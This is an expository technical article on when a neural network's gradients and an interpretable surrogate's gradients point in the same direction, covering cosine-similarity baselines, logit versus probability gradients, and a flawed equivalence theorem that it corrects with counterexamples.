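# When the Gradients of a Neural Network and Its Interpretable Surrogate Point in the Same Direction

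## What does it mean for a network and its surrogate to have gradients in the same direction?

An interpretable surrogate is a function simple enough for a person to read that stands in for a neural network, such as a short formula, a linear model or a decision tree with few branches. Networks are hard to read because they combine a great many simple steps. A network passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Such a network is tiny by present standards, but even with only two inputs it has about a million adjustable weights.

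Most methods compare a surrogate with its network by their outputs. Others compare their gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. Some of these compare only the direction of the gradients and ignore their length. This loses information, though often people couldn't have interpreted the length anyway.

Matching outputs is the more familiar way to build a surrogate. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe it as choosing, from all functions g of some readable kind, the one that minimises L(g, f) + λR(g), where f is the network. The term L measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the network's, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Fidelity is how closely the two sets of outputs match on a stated set of inputs,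 whereas faithfulness concerns what the network actually computes or relies on. The stated set matters because, as Vidal and Ferry point out, most surrogates need only agree with the original on a finite set of examples, and exact copies are rare. One exception they describe is a method that turns a random forest, which combines many decision trees, into a single tree that makes the same prediction for every possible input.

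Surrogates also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A global surrogate is one function for all inputs, while a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a new input needs a new surrogate. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016. The textbook chapter *LIME* explains that the method feeds variations of the data into the network and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

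Suppose a network computes exactly x1² + 2x2² from two inputs x1 and x2. That formula would be a perfect global surrogate. The linear function 2x1 + 4x2 − 3 is a good local surrogate around the point (1, 1). It gives 3.6 at (1.1, 1.1), where the true value is 3.63, but −9 at (−1, −1), where the true value is 3. When no single simple formula fits the network, a global surrogate may smooth away regions in which the network behaves differently. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends stating how large each neighbourhood is, what fraction of test cases the local fits cover acceptably, and where the local and global explanations differ.

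### Gradients and level sets

The function g(x1, x2) = x1² + 2x2² is a convenient example for everything that follows; Wetzel used it as the hidden rule in the first of his experiments. A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input grows and the others stay put. For g the two partial derivatives are 2x1 and 4x2. The gradient, with the symbol ∇g, is the list of all the partial derivatives, which one can draw as an arrow in the space of inputs. At (1, 1) it is (2, 4), and these are also the coefficients of the local linear surrogate above. (Training a network relies on gradients too, but those describe the effect of changing the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the inputs move.)

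The arrow (2, 4) has length √(2² + 4²) = √20, or about 4.47. Dividing the arrow by its length gives the gradient direction, (0.447, 0.894), which has length 1. The gradient of g is zero at the origin, so its length is zero and its direction is undefined.

A small step at an angle θ to the gradient changes the output at a rate equal to the length of the gradient times cos θ. The calculus notes *Directional Derivatives and Gradient Vectors* use this to show that the function rises fastest along the gradient, falls fastest in the opposite direction, and has a rate of change of zero at right angles to it. From (1, 1), where g is 3, the step (0.01, 0.02) follows the gradient and takes g to 3.1009. An equally long step at right angles to the gradient, (0.02, −0.01), takes g only to 3.0006.

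A level set is the set of all inputs at which a function takes one particular value. Contour lines on a map are level sets of altitude. The level set of g through (1, 1) is the ellipse x1² + 2x2² = 3, and the gradient at (1, 1) is perpendicular to it. Suppose a point r(t) moves along the ellipse as t increases. Since g(r(t)) stays constant, its rate of change, the dot product of ∇g and the velocity r′(t), is zero. The velocity is tangent to the ellipse, so the gradient is perpendicular to the ellipse. The same argument works with n inputs, where the level set is generally a surface of n − 1 dimensions.

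A gradient's direction therefore gives the orientation of the level set at that point and the side on which the function increases. Its length measures how closely spaced the neighbouring level sets are.

### How large a cosine arises by chance

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Parallel gradients can therefore have a cosine similarity of either 1 or −1. For example, at (1, 1) the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of −g is (−2, −4), so the two are parallel but their cosine similarity is −1.

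In practice the cosine is usually below 1, so one has to judge whether it is high. Suppose the surrogate for g is x1² + x2², which has the wrong coefficient on the second term. At (1, 1) its gradient is (2, 2) and g's is (2, 4), so the cosine is 12/√160, or about 0.949. Although this is close to 1, the gradients are still about 18 degrees apart, and in two dimensions about one in ten random directions would be at least as close to g's gradient.

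The chance level of the cosine falls as the number of inputs grows. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random directions in n dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/n. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√n in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the whole distribution, in which the probability density of the angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻². Every angle is equally likely when n = 2, but the density concentrates around the right angle as n grows, so random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular.

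The significance of a cosine of 0.3 depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, 40% of random directions have a cosine of at least 0.3 with a given direction. In ten dimensions 18.5% do, and in a hundred about one in a thousand. In 2,000 dimensions the typical chance value is 0.022, so 0.3 is more than thirteen standard deviations out, and the probability of reaching it by chance is below one in 10⁴². A cosine of 0.3 in 2,000 dimensions is therefore overwhelming evidence that two gradients have something in common, even though they are 73 degrees apart and so far from pointing in the same direction.

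This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is seldom true of real vectors. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems that represent passages of text as vectors, calculates that the cosines of random pairs in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.036, with over 99.7% within 0.108 of zero. It cautions that the vectors inside such systems share common components, which make this idealised figure too lenient a test. For example, if two lists of 2,000 numbers are filled independently, with each number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their cosine will be about 0.75, because every entry is positive and so both vectors point in broadly the same direction.

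*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* addresses this problem with a second baseline, built from the real data. It tests vectors that run from human-written passages to machine-written versions of them. To build the baseline, it repeatedly reverses a random selection of these vectors, which preserves their lengths and the lines they lie along but removes any consistent orientation. A comparable check for gradients would pair the surrogate's gradient at one input with the network's gradient at another. If the mismatched pairs have nearly as high a cosine similarity as the matched ones, the cosine reflects a pattern common to all the gradients and is little evidence of agreement at any particular input.

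The cosine between two gradients can also depend on the units of the inputs. If x2 is a length and its unit changes from centimetres to millimetres, every partial derivative with respect to x2 shrinks by a factor of ten. The gradients (2, 4) and (2, 2) become (2, 0.4) and (2, 0.2), and their cosine rises from 0.949 to 0.995, although neither function has changed. A cosine of exactly 1 stays the same under any such change of units, but a lower cosine depends partly on how the experimenter scaled the inputs.

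### One quantity on two scales

Two functions can take different values and still have the same level sets. For example, ln(1 + g) equals 1.386 everywhere on the ellipse where g is 3. It is also constant on every other ellipse of the family, with larger values on larger ellipses. In general, such a function has the form f(x) = φ(g(x)), where the outer function φ takes one number and returns one number. If φ is increasing and its slope is never zero, the gradient of f points in the same direction as the gradient of g and can differ only in length.

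The table sets g beside some relatives and one impostor, all at the point (1, 1).

| Function | Value | Gradient | Gradient direction | Level set through (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = x1² + 2x2² | 3 | (2, 4) | (0.447, 0.894) | ellipse x1² + 2x2² = 3 |
| g + 5 | 8 | (2, 4) | (0.447, 0.894) | the same ellipse |
| ln(1 + g) | 1.386 | (0.5, 1) | (0.447, 0.894) | the same ellipse |
| e to the power g | 20.09 | (40.2, 80.3) | (0.447, 0.894) | the same ellipse |
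| −g | −3 | (−2, −4) | (−0.447, −0.894) | the same ellipse |
| x1² + x2² + 1 | 3 | (2, 2) | (0.707, 0.707) | circle x1² + x2² = 2 |

The last function matches g only in value at this point. The logarithm and the exponential have values far from g's there, but their gradients point in the same direction as g's.

A network and its surrogate can match in output, gradient, or gradient direction, listed from strictest to loosest. If two differentiable functions have the same outputs throughout a region, they have the same gradient there, and therefore the same gradient direction wherever the gradient is not zero. The converses are false. The functions g and g + 5 have the same gradient but different outputs, and where g is positive, g and its logarithm have the same gradient direction but different gradients and outputs. These implications hold for exact equality, and outputs that are merely close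 do not guarantee close gradients.

For a classifier, one must also specify which output is meant. A network that sorts inputs into two classes first computes a number f, the logit, then passes it through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The result, F, serves as the probability of one class. The decision boundary, where F is one half and f is zero, is a single level set. In his first experiment, Wetzel drew 10,000 random points, labelled them according to whether g = x1² + 2x2² exceeded 1 (with 1% noise), and trained a network on the labels. The labels recorded only which side of the ellipse g = 1 a point lay on, so they did not determine how fast the logit should rise with g. When Wetzel plotted the logit against g, the resulting curve, φ, was close to a straight line but not exactly straight.

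The labels did not require the logit to depend on g alone. The function (g − 1)(1 + x1²) is positive exactly where g exceeds 1, so it classifies every point correctly, but its gradient at (1, 1) is (8, 8), in the direction (0.707, 0.707). Perfect classification therefore does not establish that f = φ(g) away from the boundary, where this form is a finding about a particular trained network.

When the form does hold, gradient direction is the useful thing to compare, because a network may encode a readable quantity, such as x1² + 2x2², on a scale that no short formula describes. Comparing directions ignores the scale, so one can look for g without first working out φ.

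## Why does an increasing outer function leave the direction unchanged?

Suppose f(x) = φ(g(x)), and move one input, xᵢ, by a small amount h. The surrogate's value changes by about h times its partial derivative ∂g/∂xᵢ. The outer function then turns each unit of change in g into φ′(g(x)) units of change in f, where φ′ is the slope of φ. Dividing the total change in f by h and letting h shrink gives the chain rule:

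∂f/∂xᵢ = φ′(g(x)) · ∂g/∂xᵢ

The factor φ′(g(x)) does not depend on which input moved. Every partial derivative of f is therefore the matching partial derivative of g times one common number, and the same holds for the whole gradient:

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x)

Multiplying a vector by a number can change its length or reverse it, but cannot turn it onto a different line. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction if φ′ is positive at g(x), and in opposite directions if it is negative. If φ′ is zero there, ∇f is zero and has no direction, even if g is steep at that point.

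The outer function φ(t) = (t − 3)² produces all of these cases from the running example, g = x1² + 2x2². Its slope is 2(t − 3). At (2, 1), where g is 6, the factor is 6 and the gradient (4, 4) becomes (24, 24). At (1, 0), where g is 1, the factor is −4 and (2, 0) becomes (−8, 0). At (1, 1), where g is 3, the factor is zero and (2, 4) becomes (0, 0). Since the factor depends on x only through g(x), it is constant on each level set, so the gradient of f is zero on the whole ellipse g = 3.

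### The condition on the outer function

An increasing φ never has a negative slope, but its slope can be zero in places. Wetzel assumes that φ is continuously differentiable and invertible, meaning that the value of f determines the value of g, and wrongly infers that φ′ is never zero. Patel and Wetzel (2025) make the same inference in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, which extends the method from classifiers to neurons inside a network. A counterexample is φ(t) = t³, which is invertible because every number has exactly one cube root, but whose slope 3t² is zero at t = 0.

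With f = (g − 3)³, for instance, one can always recover g from f. But the gradient of f is 3(g − 3)²∇g, which is zero on the ellipse g = 3, where the gradient of g is not. Both papers define a function as equivalent to g if, at every input, either its unit gradient equals that of g or both gradients are zero. At (1, 1), which is on the ellipse, only the gradient of f is zero, so f is not equivalent to g under this definition, even though f = φ(g) with an invertible φ.

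Points where φ′ = 0 hardly matter in practice. An invertible φ cannot be flat over a whole interval, so for any φ likely to arise, φ′ is zero only at isolated values of g, and g almost never takes those values at randomly drawn inputs.

The sign matters more, because an invertible function can also be decreasing. If φ(t) = −t, then f = −g and the two gradients point in opposite directions. So −g fails the papers' test at every input except the origin, where both gradients are zero, even though it contains the same information as g.

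Five of the twelve formulas that Patel and Wetzel retrieved from Siamese networks have the opposite sign to the textbook expression. A Siamese network assigns each input a position, and training moves related inputs closer together and unrelated inputs farther apart. Flipping the sign of a neuron leaves the distances between positions unchanged, so training does not favor a quantity over its negative. In one experiment, the related inputs were 2 × 2 matrices with the same determinant, A11A22 − A12A21, and Patel and Wetzel retrieved A12A21 − A11A22. In another, they retrieved the sum of the diagonal entries divided by −0.878.

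These reversed formulas are the correct answers. If a neuron's value rises as the determinant falls, the neuron's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of minus the determinant, not of the determinant itself. A search that requires equal unit gradients moves the minus sign from φ into g. This works whenever the permitted formulas include −g along with g, as they do if subtraction is allowed. The error makes the stated equivalence wrong, but the method is still usable.

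The condition that makes the equivalence right in this direction is φ′(t) > 0 for every value t that g takes. The unit gradients of f and g are then equal wherever ∇g is not zero, and where ∇g is zero, so is ∇f. (Whether equal directions everywhere imply f = φ(g) is a separate question.)

If the sign doesn't matter, it is enough to require that φ′ is never zero and to check whether the gradients are parallel by comparing the absolute value of the cosine similarity with 1. The sign is still worth recording, because a continuous φ′ that is never zero cannot change sign, so the cosine should be 1 throughout a connected region or −1 throughout it. For f = (g − 3)², the cosine is −1 inside the ellipse g = 3 and 1 outside. Its absolute value is 1 in both places, which would count as perfect agreement, although f has the same value where g is 2 as where g is 4.

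### Why the logit and not the probability

The sigmoid at the end of a two-class network has a positive slope everywhere, so in exact arithmetic it does not change the gradient's direction. Its slope is F(1 − F), where F is its output. Suppose F = sigmoid(g − 1), so the logit is f = g − 1. At (1, 1) the logit is 2 and F is 0.881, so the slope is 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.105. The gradient of F is (0.210, 0.420), and dividing it by its length gives (0.447, 0.894), the same unit vector as for g.

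At (3, 3) the logit is 26, so 1 − F and the factor are both about 5 × 10⁻¹². The factor shrinks the gradient of g from (6, 12) to roughly (3 × 10⁻¹¹, 6 × 10⁻¹¹). The result still points in the right direction, but a computer may calculate it as zero. Among the 32-bit numbers commonly used for neural networks, the largest one below 1 differs from 1 by 6 × 10⁻⁸. F is much closer to 1 than that, so the computer stores it as exactly 1. In the widely used machine-learning library TensorFlow, *tf.raw_ops.SigmoidGrad* computes this derivative by multiplying the incoming gradient by y(1 − y), where y is the stored output. When y = 1, the product is zero and has no direction. In this example, that happens once g passes about 18.

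A network that is extremely confident of the class at F = 1 can lose its gradient direction to rounding, while one equally confident of the class at F = 0 keeps it. Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1, so an F of 5 × 10⁻¹² keeps its seven digits and y(1 − y) is computed correctly.

Differentiating the logit avoids the problem, since the gradient of g − 1 at (3, 3) is (6, 12). This requires taking the logit from inside the network, because 26 cannot be recovered from F once F has been rounded to 1. Wetzel removes the final sigmoid for this reason, and also advises against sigmoids in the hidden layers.

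He also discards every input for which F lies outside the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999, which corresponds to logits beyond about ±9.2, because, he says, the sigmoid is nearly flat there and suppresses the gradient. This is a reason to distrust the gradient of F, but not the gradient of the logit, which doesn't contain the sigmoid's slope. A better reason is that inputs the network already classifies correctly with F this close to 0 or 1 have almost no influence on the weights during training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is F minus the correct label, which is 0 or 1. If the label is 1 and F is above 0.9999, the derivative is smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. The logit for such an input is largely a by-product of what the network learned from other inputs, so f = φ(g) may describe it poorly.

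### More than two classes

A network with K classes computes logits z1 to zK and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Each probability depends on all the logits, so two inputs can have the same zₖ but different pₖ. This means no outer function φ satisfies pₖ = φ(zₖ), and the chain-rule result does not apply to zₖ and pₖ.

The logarithm of pₖ is zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating it gives

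∇log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

The logarithm is increasing, so the gradient of pₖ points in the same direction as the gradient of log pₖ. The formula is the gradient of class k's logit minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the probabilities. In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) use the same relation to interpret a classifier whose class scores are explicit formulas. A feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the weighted average of its effects on all the scores.

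With three classes and logits z = (x1, x2, 0), the probabilities at the origin are all 1/3. The gradient of z1 is (1, 0), while that of log p1 is (1, 0) − (1/3)(1, 0) − (1/3)(0, 1) = (2/3, −1/3). The cosine between them is 0.894, an angle of about 27 degrees. Raising x2 leaves z1 unchanged but lowers p1, because it makes the second class more probable.

The gradients of a class's logit and its probability can point in opposite directions. For example, if the logits are (x1, 2x1, 0), then at x1 = 1 the probabilities are about 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the derivative of log p1 with respect to x1 is 1 − 1.575 = −0.575. Increasing x1 raises the first class's logit but lowers its probability, because the second logit rises twice as fast.

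With two classes, the rule holds again if we use the difference of the logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(z1) gives p1 = sigmoid(z1 − z2), so f = z1 − z2 plays the same role as the single logit in the earlier examples. With more classes, the same approach works for any pair, since log(pₐ/p_b) = zₐ − z_b. Explaining this difference shows why the network ranks class a above class b, but does not cover the other classes.

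*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to compare language models. A language model computes a logit for every possible next token, or fragment of text, but outsiders can often see only the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Each log-probability equals the token's logit minus a constant that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels this constant, so for a true-or-false question, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

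The log-odds, log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)), is the right quantity for explaining one class against all the others together. It equals zₖ − log Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum is over the classes other than k. Since pₖ is the sigmoid of the log-odds, their gradients point in the same direction by the chain rule. The gradient of the log-odds is ∇zₖ minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients ∇zⱼ, where each weight is that class's share of the remaining probability, 1 − pₖ. In the first three-class example, this gradient is (1, −1/2), which is 1.5 times (2/3, −1/3).

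Wang and Wang proposed the same weighted contrast in 2022 to explain image classifiers. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments with nine trained image networks. They shifted every pixel of an image up or down in small steps, following the sign of its partial derivative, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. Subtracting only the strongest rival's gradient had a similar effect to the weighted contrast.

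The choice also affects heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that count for or against a class. Eriksson and colleagues made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the activations of a hidden layer by the gradients with respect to them. They took photographs of birds for which a network's second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, kept the regions that counted in favour of that class, and blurred the rest. This raised the class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability from 0.288 to 0.461 when the heatmaps were made from logits, and to 0.759 when they were made from the contrast.

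Wetzel's method can be applied to networks with more than two classes, as he says, but the choice of f matters. A formula matched to ∇zₖ describes a logit, and may mislead readers about what makes the network choose class k.

#### Adding the same function to every logit

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a further defect of a single softmax logit. Adding the same function h(x) to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged at every input, because the factor exp(h(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But it changes the gradient of each logit by ∇h, which can be anything. The table shows this for z = (x1, x2, 0) at the origin.

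| Function added to all logits | Gradient of z1 | Gradient of log p1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3) | 0.894 |
| 5x2 | (1, 5) | (2/3, −1/3) | −0.263 |
| −2x1 | (−1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3) | −0.894 |

All three networks are the same classifier, but the gradient of the first logit points in opposite directions in the first and last networks.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs. They added to every logit ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. The outputs did not change. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.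 The change needed no retraining, and further training would not undo it. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

That manipulation was deliberate, and the logit gradients of ordinary networks are more informative. Srinivas and Fleuret find this puzzling because the probabilities don't require it. They hypothesize that exp(zₖ) roughly estimates, up to a constant, how common an input is among the members of class k. They report that training a network to improve this estimate made its logit gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and that making the estimate worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, the gradient of a softmax logit partly describes what typical members of a class look like, which isn't the same as what separates the class from others.

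None of this affects a two-class network with a single sigmoid output, because F completely determines the logit, ln(F/(1 − F)). Differences between softmax logits are also unaffected, because the added function h cancels.

#### Vanishing gradients with softmax

The gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all point in the same direction but differ in length. If w is the gradient of the log-odds, then ∇log pₖ = (1 − pₖ)w and ∇pₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ)w. Taking the logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing when pₖ is close to 0, but not when pₖ is close to 1, as it usually is for the class the network chooses. Only the log-odds avoid both problems, provided they are computed from the logits.

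In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally recommend probabilities but say logits may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. Using the log-odds makes this compromise unnecessary, because their gradient has the same direction as the probability's and does not vanish merely because the network is confident.

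In the example that Lerma and Lucas show in the same paper, switching from probabilities to log-probabilities made barely any visible difference to Grad-CAM heatmaps. This is expected, because the switch multiplies all the gradients for an image by one positive number. The switch did affect RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that combines gradients from a series of images between a baseline and the actual image. The multiplier, 1/pₖ, varies along the series, so the switch changes how much each image contributes. When a method adds up gradients from different inputs, agreement in direction at each input does not guarantee the same result.

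### What the direction leaves out

Dividing a gradient by its length removes the factor φ′(g(x)), and with it all information about how strongly the output responds to changes in the inputs. For example, the gradient of F = sigmoid(g − 1) happens to point in the same direction at (1, 1) and (3, 3), but its length is 0.47 at the first point and about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ at the second. Someone who wants to know whether a small change in the inputs could alter the network's decision needs the lengths, or at least the value of F.

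Gradient directions also don't determine the surrogate's scale or units. One of Patel and Wetzel's networks learned the energy of an oscillating particle, ½v² + ½x², and their search returned v² + x². The search could not have recovered the factor of ½ from gradient directions, and the 0.878 in their other formula has no meaning for the same reason. Such a constant multiplier could equally be a conversion from joules to another unit of energy.

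Economists put up with the same loss on purpose. A utility function assigns a number to each combination of goods to represent what a consumer prefers, and only the ranking matters, since nobody can measure utility in natural units. Autor (2025), in *Consumer preference and the theory of choice*, a set of lecture slides, shows that an increasing transformation of utility preserves the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good makes up for losing a little of another. That rate is a ratio of two partial derivatives, and the factor φ′ cancels in it. (The slides contain the slip about zero slopes too: they state that a differentiable increasing function always has a positive derivative, and then list y³ as an example.)

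The gradient's direction also doesn't determine a classifier's threshold. The rules g > 1 and g > 3 put the boundary on different ellipses, but g − 1 and g − 3 have identical gradients. Wetzel considers this a minor limitation because, once g is known, finding the threshold is a one-variable problem that can be solved by plotting F against g and seeing where F crosses one half. The same plot can be used to estimate all of φ.

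However, the outer function and g cannot be separated this way when there is only one input. The gradient then has one component, so its direction is just a plus or minus sign. All functions with a positive slope, such as x and eˣ, have the same gradient direction everywhere, so the whole formula counts as outer function and nothing is left for g to describe. Wetzel notes that his method therefore cannot learn functions of one variable.

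## If the directions agree everywhere, is the network a function of the surrogate?

If f = φ(g) and φ has a positive slope, the gradients of f and g point in the same direction. Anyone who searches for g by matching directions relies on the converse, that if a formula's gradient has the same direction as the network's at every input, the network computes some function of that formula.

Wetzel states this converse as a theorem. The set of inputs, D, must be compact (closed and bounded) and simply connected, which in two dimensions means it is in one piece and has no holes. Both f and g must be continuously differentiable. If, at every input in D, their unit gradients are equal or both gradients are zero, then f = φ(g) for some invertible, continuously differentiable φ. Patel and Wetzel make the same claim about neurons inside a network, with no condition on D.

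The theorem is false as stated. It can be repaired, but this requires a condition on the level sets of g. The shape of D matters only because it affects those level sets.

### The gap in the proof

Wetzel's proof follows a path through D and adds up the changes in f. For any path, the total change in f is the integral of ∇f along it:

f(end) − f(start) = ∫ ∇f · dx

Since the gradients point in the same direction, ∇f(x) = λ(x)∇g(x), where λ(x) is the ratio of their lengths. The product ∇g · dx is the change in g over a small step, dg, so

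f(end) − f(start) = ∫ λ(x) dg

This is correct wherever ∇g is not zero. But Wetzel writes φ′(g(x)) where the formula should have λ(x). With that substitution, the integral becomes ∫ φ′(g) dg, which depends only on g at the two ends of the path, and it follows that f is a function of g.

Writing λ(x) as φ′(g(x)) assumes that the ratio of the gradients' lengths is the same at any two inputs with the same value of g. The chain rule guarantees this if f = φ(g), but that is what the proof is supposed to establish. Equal directions imply only that the ratio is positive.

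The argument does not need D to be simply connected. Since f is already defined on D, the integral of ∇f along a path in D depends only on the path's endpoints, whatever the shape of D.

### Counterexamples

Let D be the square on which x1 and x2 both run from −2 to 2, and let g = x1². Let f be x1² on the left half of the square and 2x1² on the right half. The gradient of g is (2x1, 0), and the gradient of f is (2x1, 0) on the left and (4x1, 0) on the right. Both gradients point left on the left half and right on the right half, and both are zero on the line x1 = 0. The two pieces of f join with the same slope, so f is continuously differentiable and all the conditions of the theorem hold. But g is 1 at both (−1, 0) and (1, 0), while f is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second, so no function φ satisfies f = φ(g).

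Even a smoother f need not be a function of g. The polynomial f = x1² + x1³/4 has the gradient (x1(2 + 3x1/4), 0). The factor in brackets stays between 0.5 and 3.5 on the square, so the gradient direction again matches g's everywhere. But f is 0.75 at (−1, 0) and 1.25 at (1, 0).

In both cases the level set g = 1 consists of two separate segments, x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, and any path between them crosses a line on which both gradients vanish. One might therefore blame the zero gradients, but there are counterexamples without any. Take a square on which both inputs run from 0 to 3, and cut a notch out of the top, between x1 = 1 and x1 = 2 and down to height 1. This leaves a U with two arms. Let g be the height, x2, and define f as follows:

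- up to height 1, f = x2
- in the left arm, f = x2 + (x2 − 1)²
- in the right arm, f = x2 + 2(x2 − 1)²

The slope of f with respect to height is 1 in the base, 1 + 2(x2 − 1) in the left arm and 1 + 4(x2 − 1) in the right arm. These slopes agree at height 1 and are never less than 1, so both gradients point straight up throughout the U. The U is compact and has no holes. But at height 2, f is 3 in the left arm and 4 in the right.

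The proof fails along a path between those two places. Down the left arm f falls by 2, and up the right arm it rises by 3, so it changes by 1 in total. But g starts and ends at 2, and the integral of φ′(g) from 2 to 2 is zero. At height 1.5, for instance, λ is 2 on the left arm and 3 on the right, so λ is not a function of g.

The domain can also have a simple shape. Consider g = x1² + 2x2² on the square from −2 to 2. The ellipses on which g is at most 4 fit inside the square, but its sides cut the larger ones into separate arcs. Let f = g + (g − 5)² in the upper half of the square where g exceeds 5, and f = g elsewhere. The directions agree everywhere, but f is not a function of g, because g is 8 at both (0, 2) and (0, −2), while f is 17 at the first point and 8 at the second. Wetzel drew the inputs for his experiments uniformly from ranges of this kind, so even the simplest of his formulas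 can have level sets in separate pieces on its own data.

Some quantities have disconnected level sets for physical reasons. One of Patel and Wetzel's networks was trained on the motion of a particle whose energy is ½v² + sin(x), where v is its velocity and x its position. If the energy is above 1, the particle never reverses direction, so rightward and leftward motion with the same energy are separate pieces of one level set. Training treated only measurements from the same trajectory as related, so nothing in training required the network to put the two kinds of motion on the same scale. The search returned v² + 2 sin(x), which is twice the energy, but it could have returned the same formula even if the scales had differed.

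### A corrected converse

The following version is true. Let D be an open, connected set, let f and g be continuously differentiable on it, and suppose that

- the gradient of g is never zero,
- the unit gradients of f and g are equal at every input, and
- any two inputs with the same value of g can be joined by a smooth path in D along which g keeps that value.

Then f = φ(g), where φ is continuously differentiable and its slope is positive everywhere.

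To prove it, we take two inputs with the same value of g and a path r(t) that joins them within the level set. Since g is constant along the path, ∇g · r′(t) = 0. The rate of change of f is ∇f · r′(t) = λ ∇g · r′(t), which is also zero. So f has the same value at both inputs, and hence at all inputs in the level set. We can therefore define φ(c) as the value of f at any input where g = c, which gives f = φ(g).

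To find the slope of φ at c, start from an input x where g(x) = c and take a short step in the direction of ∇g(x). Both f and g increase. The change in f divided by the change in g equals the change in φ divided by the change in its argument, and this ratio tends to λ(x) as the step shrinks. Steps in the opposite direction give the same limit. Therefore φ′(c) = λ(x), which is positive, and φ′ is continuous because λ is. This also shows that λ is the same at every input in a level set. Wetzel assumed this at the start, but it follows only once we know the level sets are connected.

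In *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information*, Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues (2021) use this approach to prove that φ exists. They allow several surrogates at once, in which case ∇f only has to be a combination of the surrogates' gradients. They want to replace slow scientific simulations with fast approximations, and they too look for g first and φ afterwards.

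Economists have had a version of the result since the 1960s. Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, restate it as a lemma in their summary of Uzawa and Goldman's *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis* (1964). If ∇f = λ(x)∇g everywhere and each indifference surface (a level set of a utility function) is connected, then f is a transformation of g. Here too, the conclusion includes the fact that λ depends only on g.

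The conditions can also hold in a domain with a hole, which is not simply connected. For example, let g = x1² + 2x2² and take the ring between the ellipses g = 1 and g = 3. Each level set in the ring is a complete ellipse, and the gradient of g is never zero there. So simple connectedness is not necessary for the converse, and the U shows that it is not sufficient either.

Bigoni and colleagues call connected level sets a necessary condition, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the domain is a square with one point removed, and g = x2. The level set through the missing point is split into two pieces, but the level sets just above it are connected. Since f is continuous, it must still have the same value on both pieces. It can take different values on the pieces only if a whole range of level sets is disconnected.

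#### Which formulas meet the condition

A linear surrogate always meets the condition on a convex domain, because the straight line between any two points where g has the same value stays inside the domain, and g keeps that value all along it. Bigoni and colleagues show that the condition also holds if g is one coordinate of a smooth map, with a smooth inverse, from a convex domain to itself. Such a map can bend straight level sets into curved ones, but it doesn't tear them, so they remain connected. For polynomials there is no easy test, because counting the separate pieces of a polynomial's level set is a hard problem in algebraic geometry.

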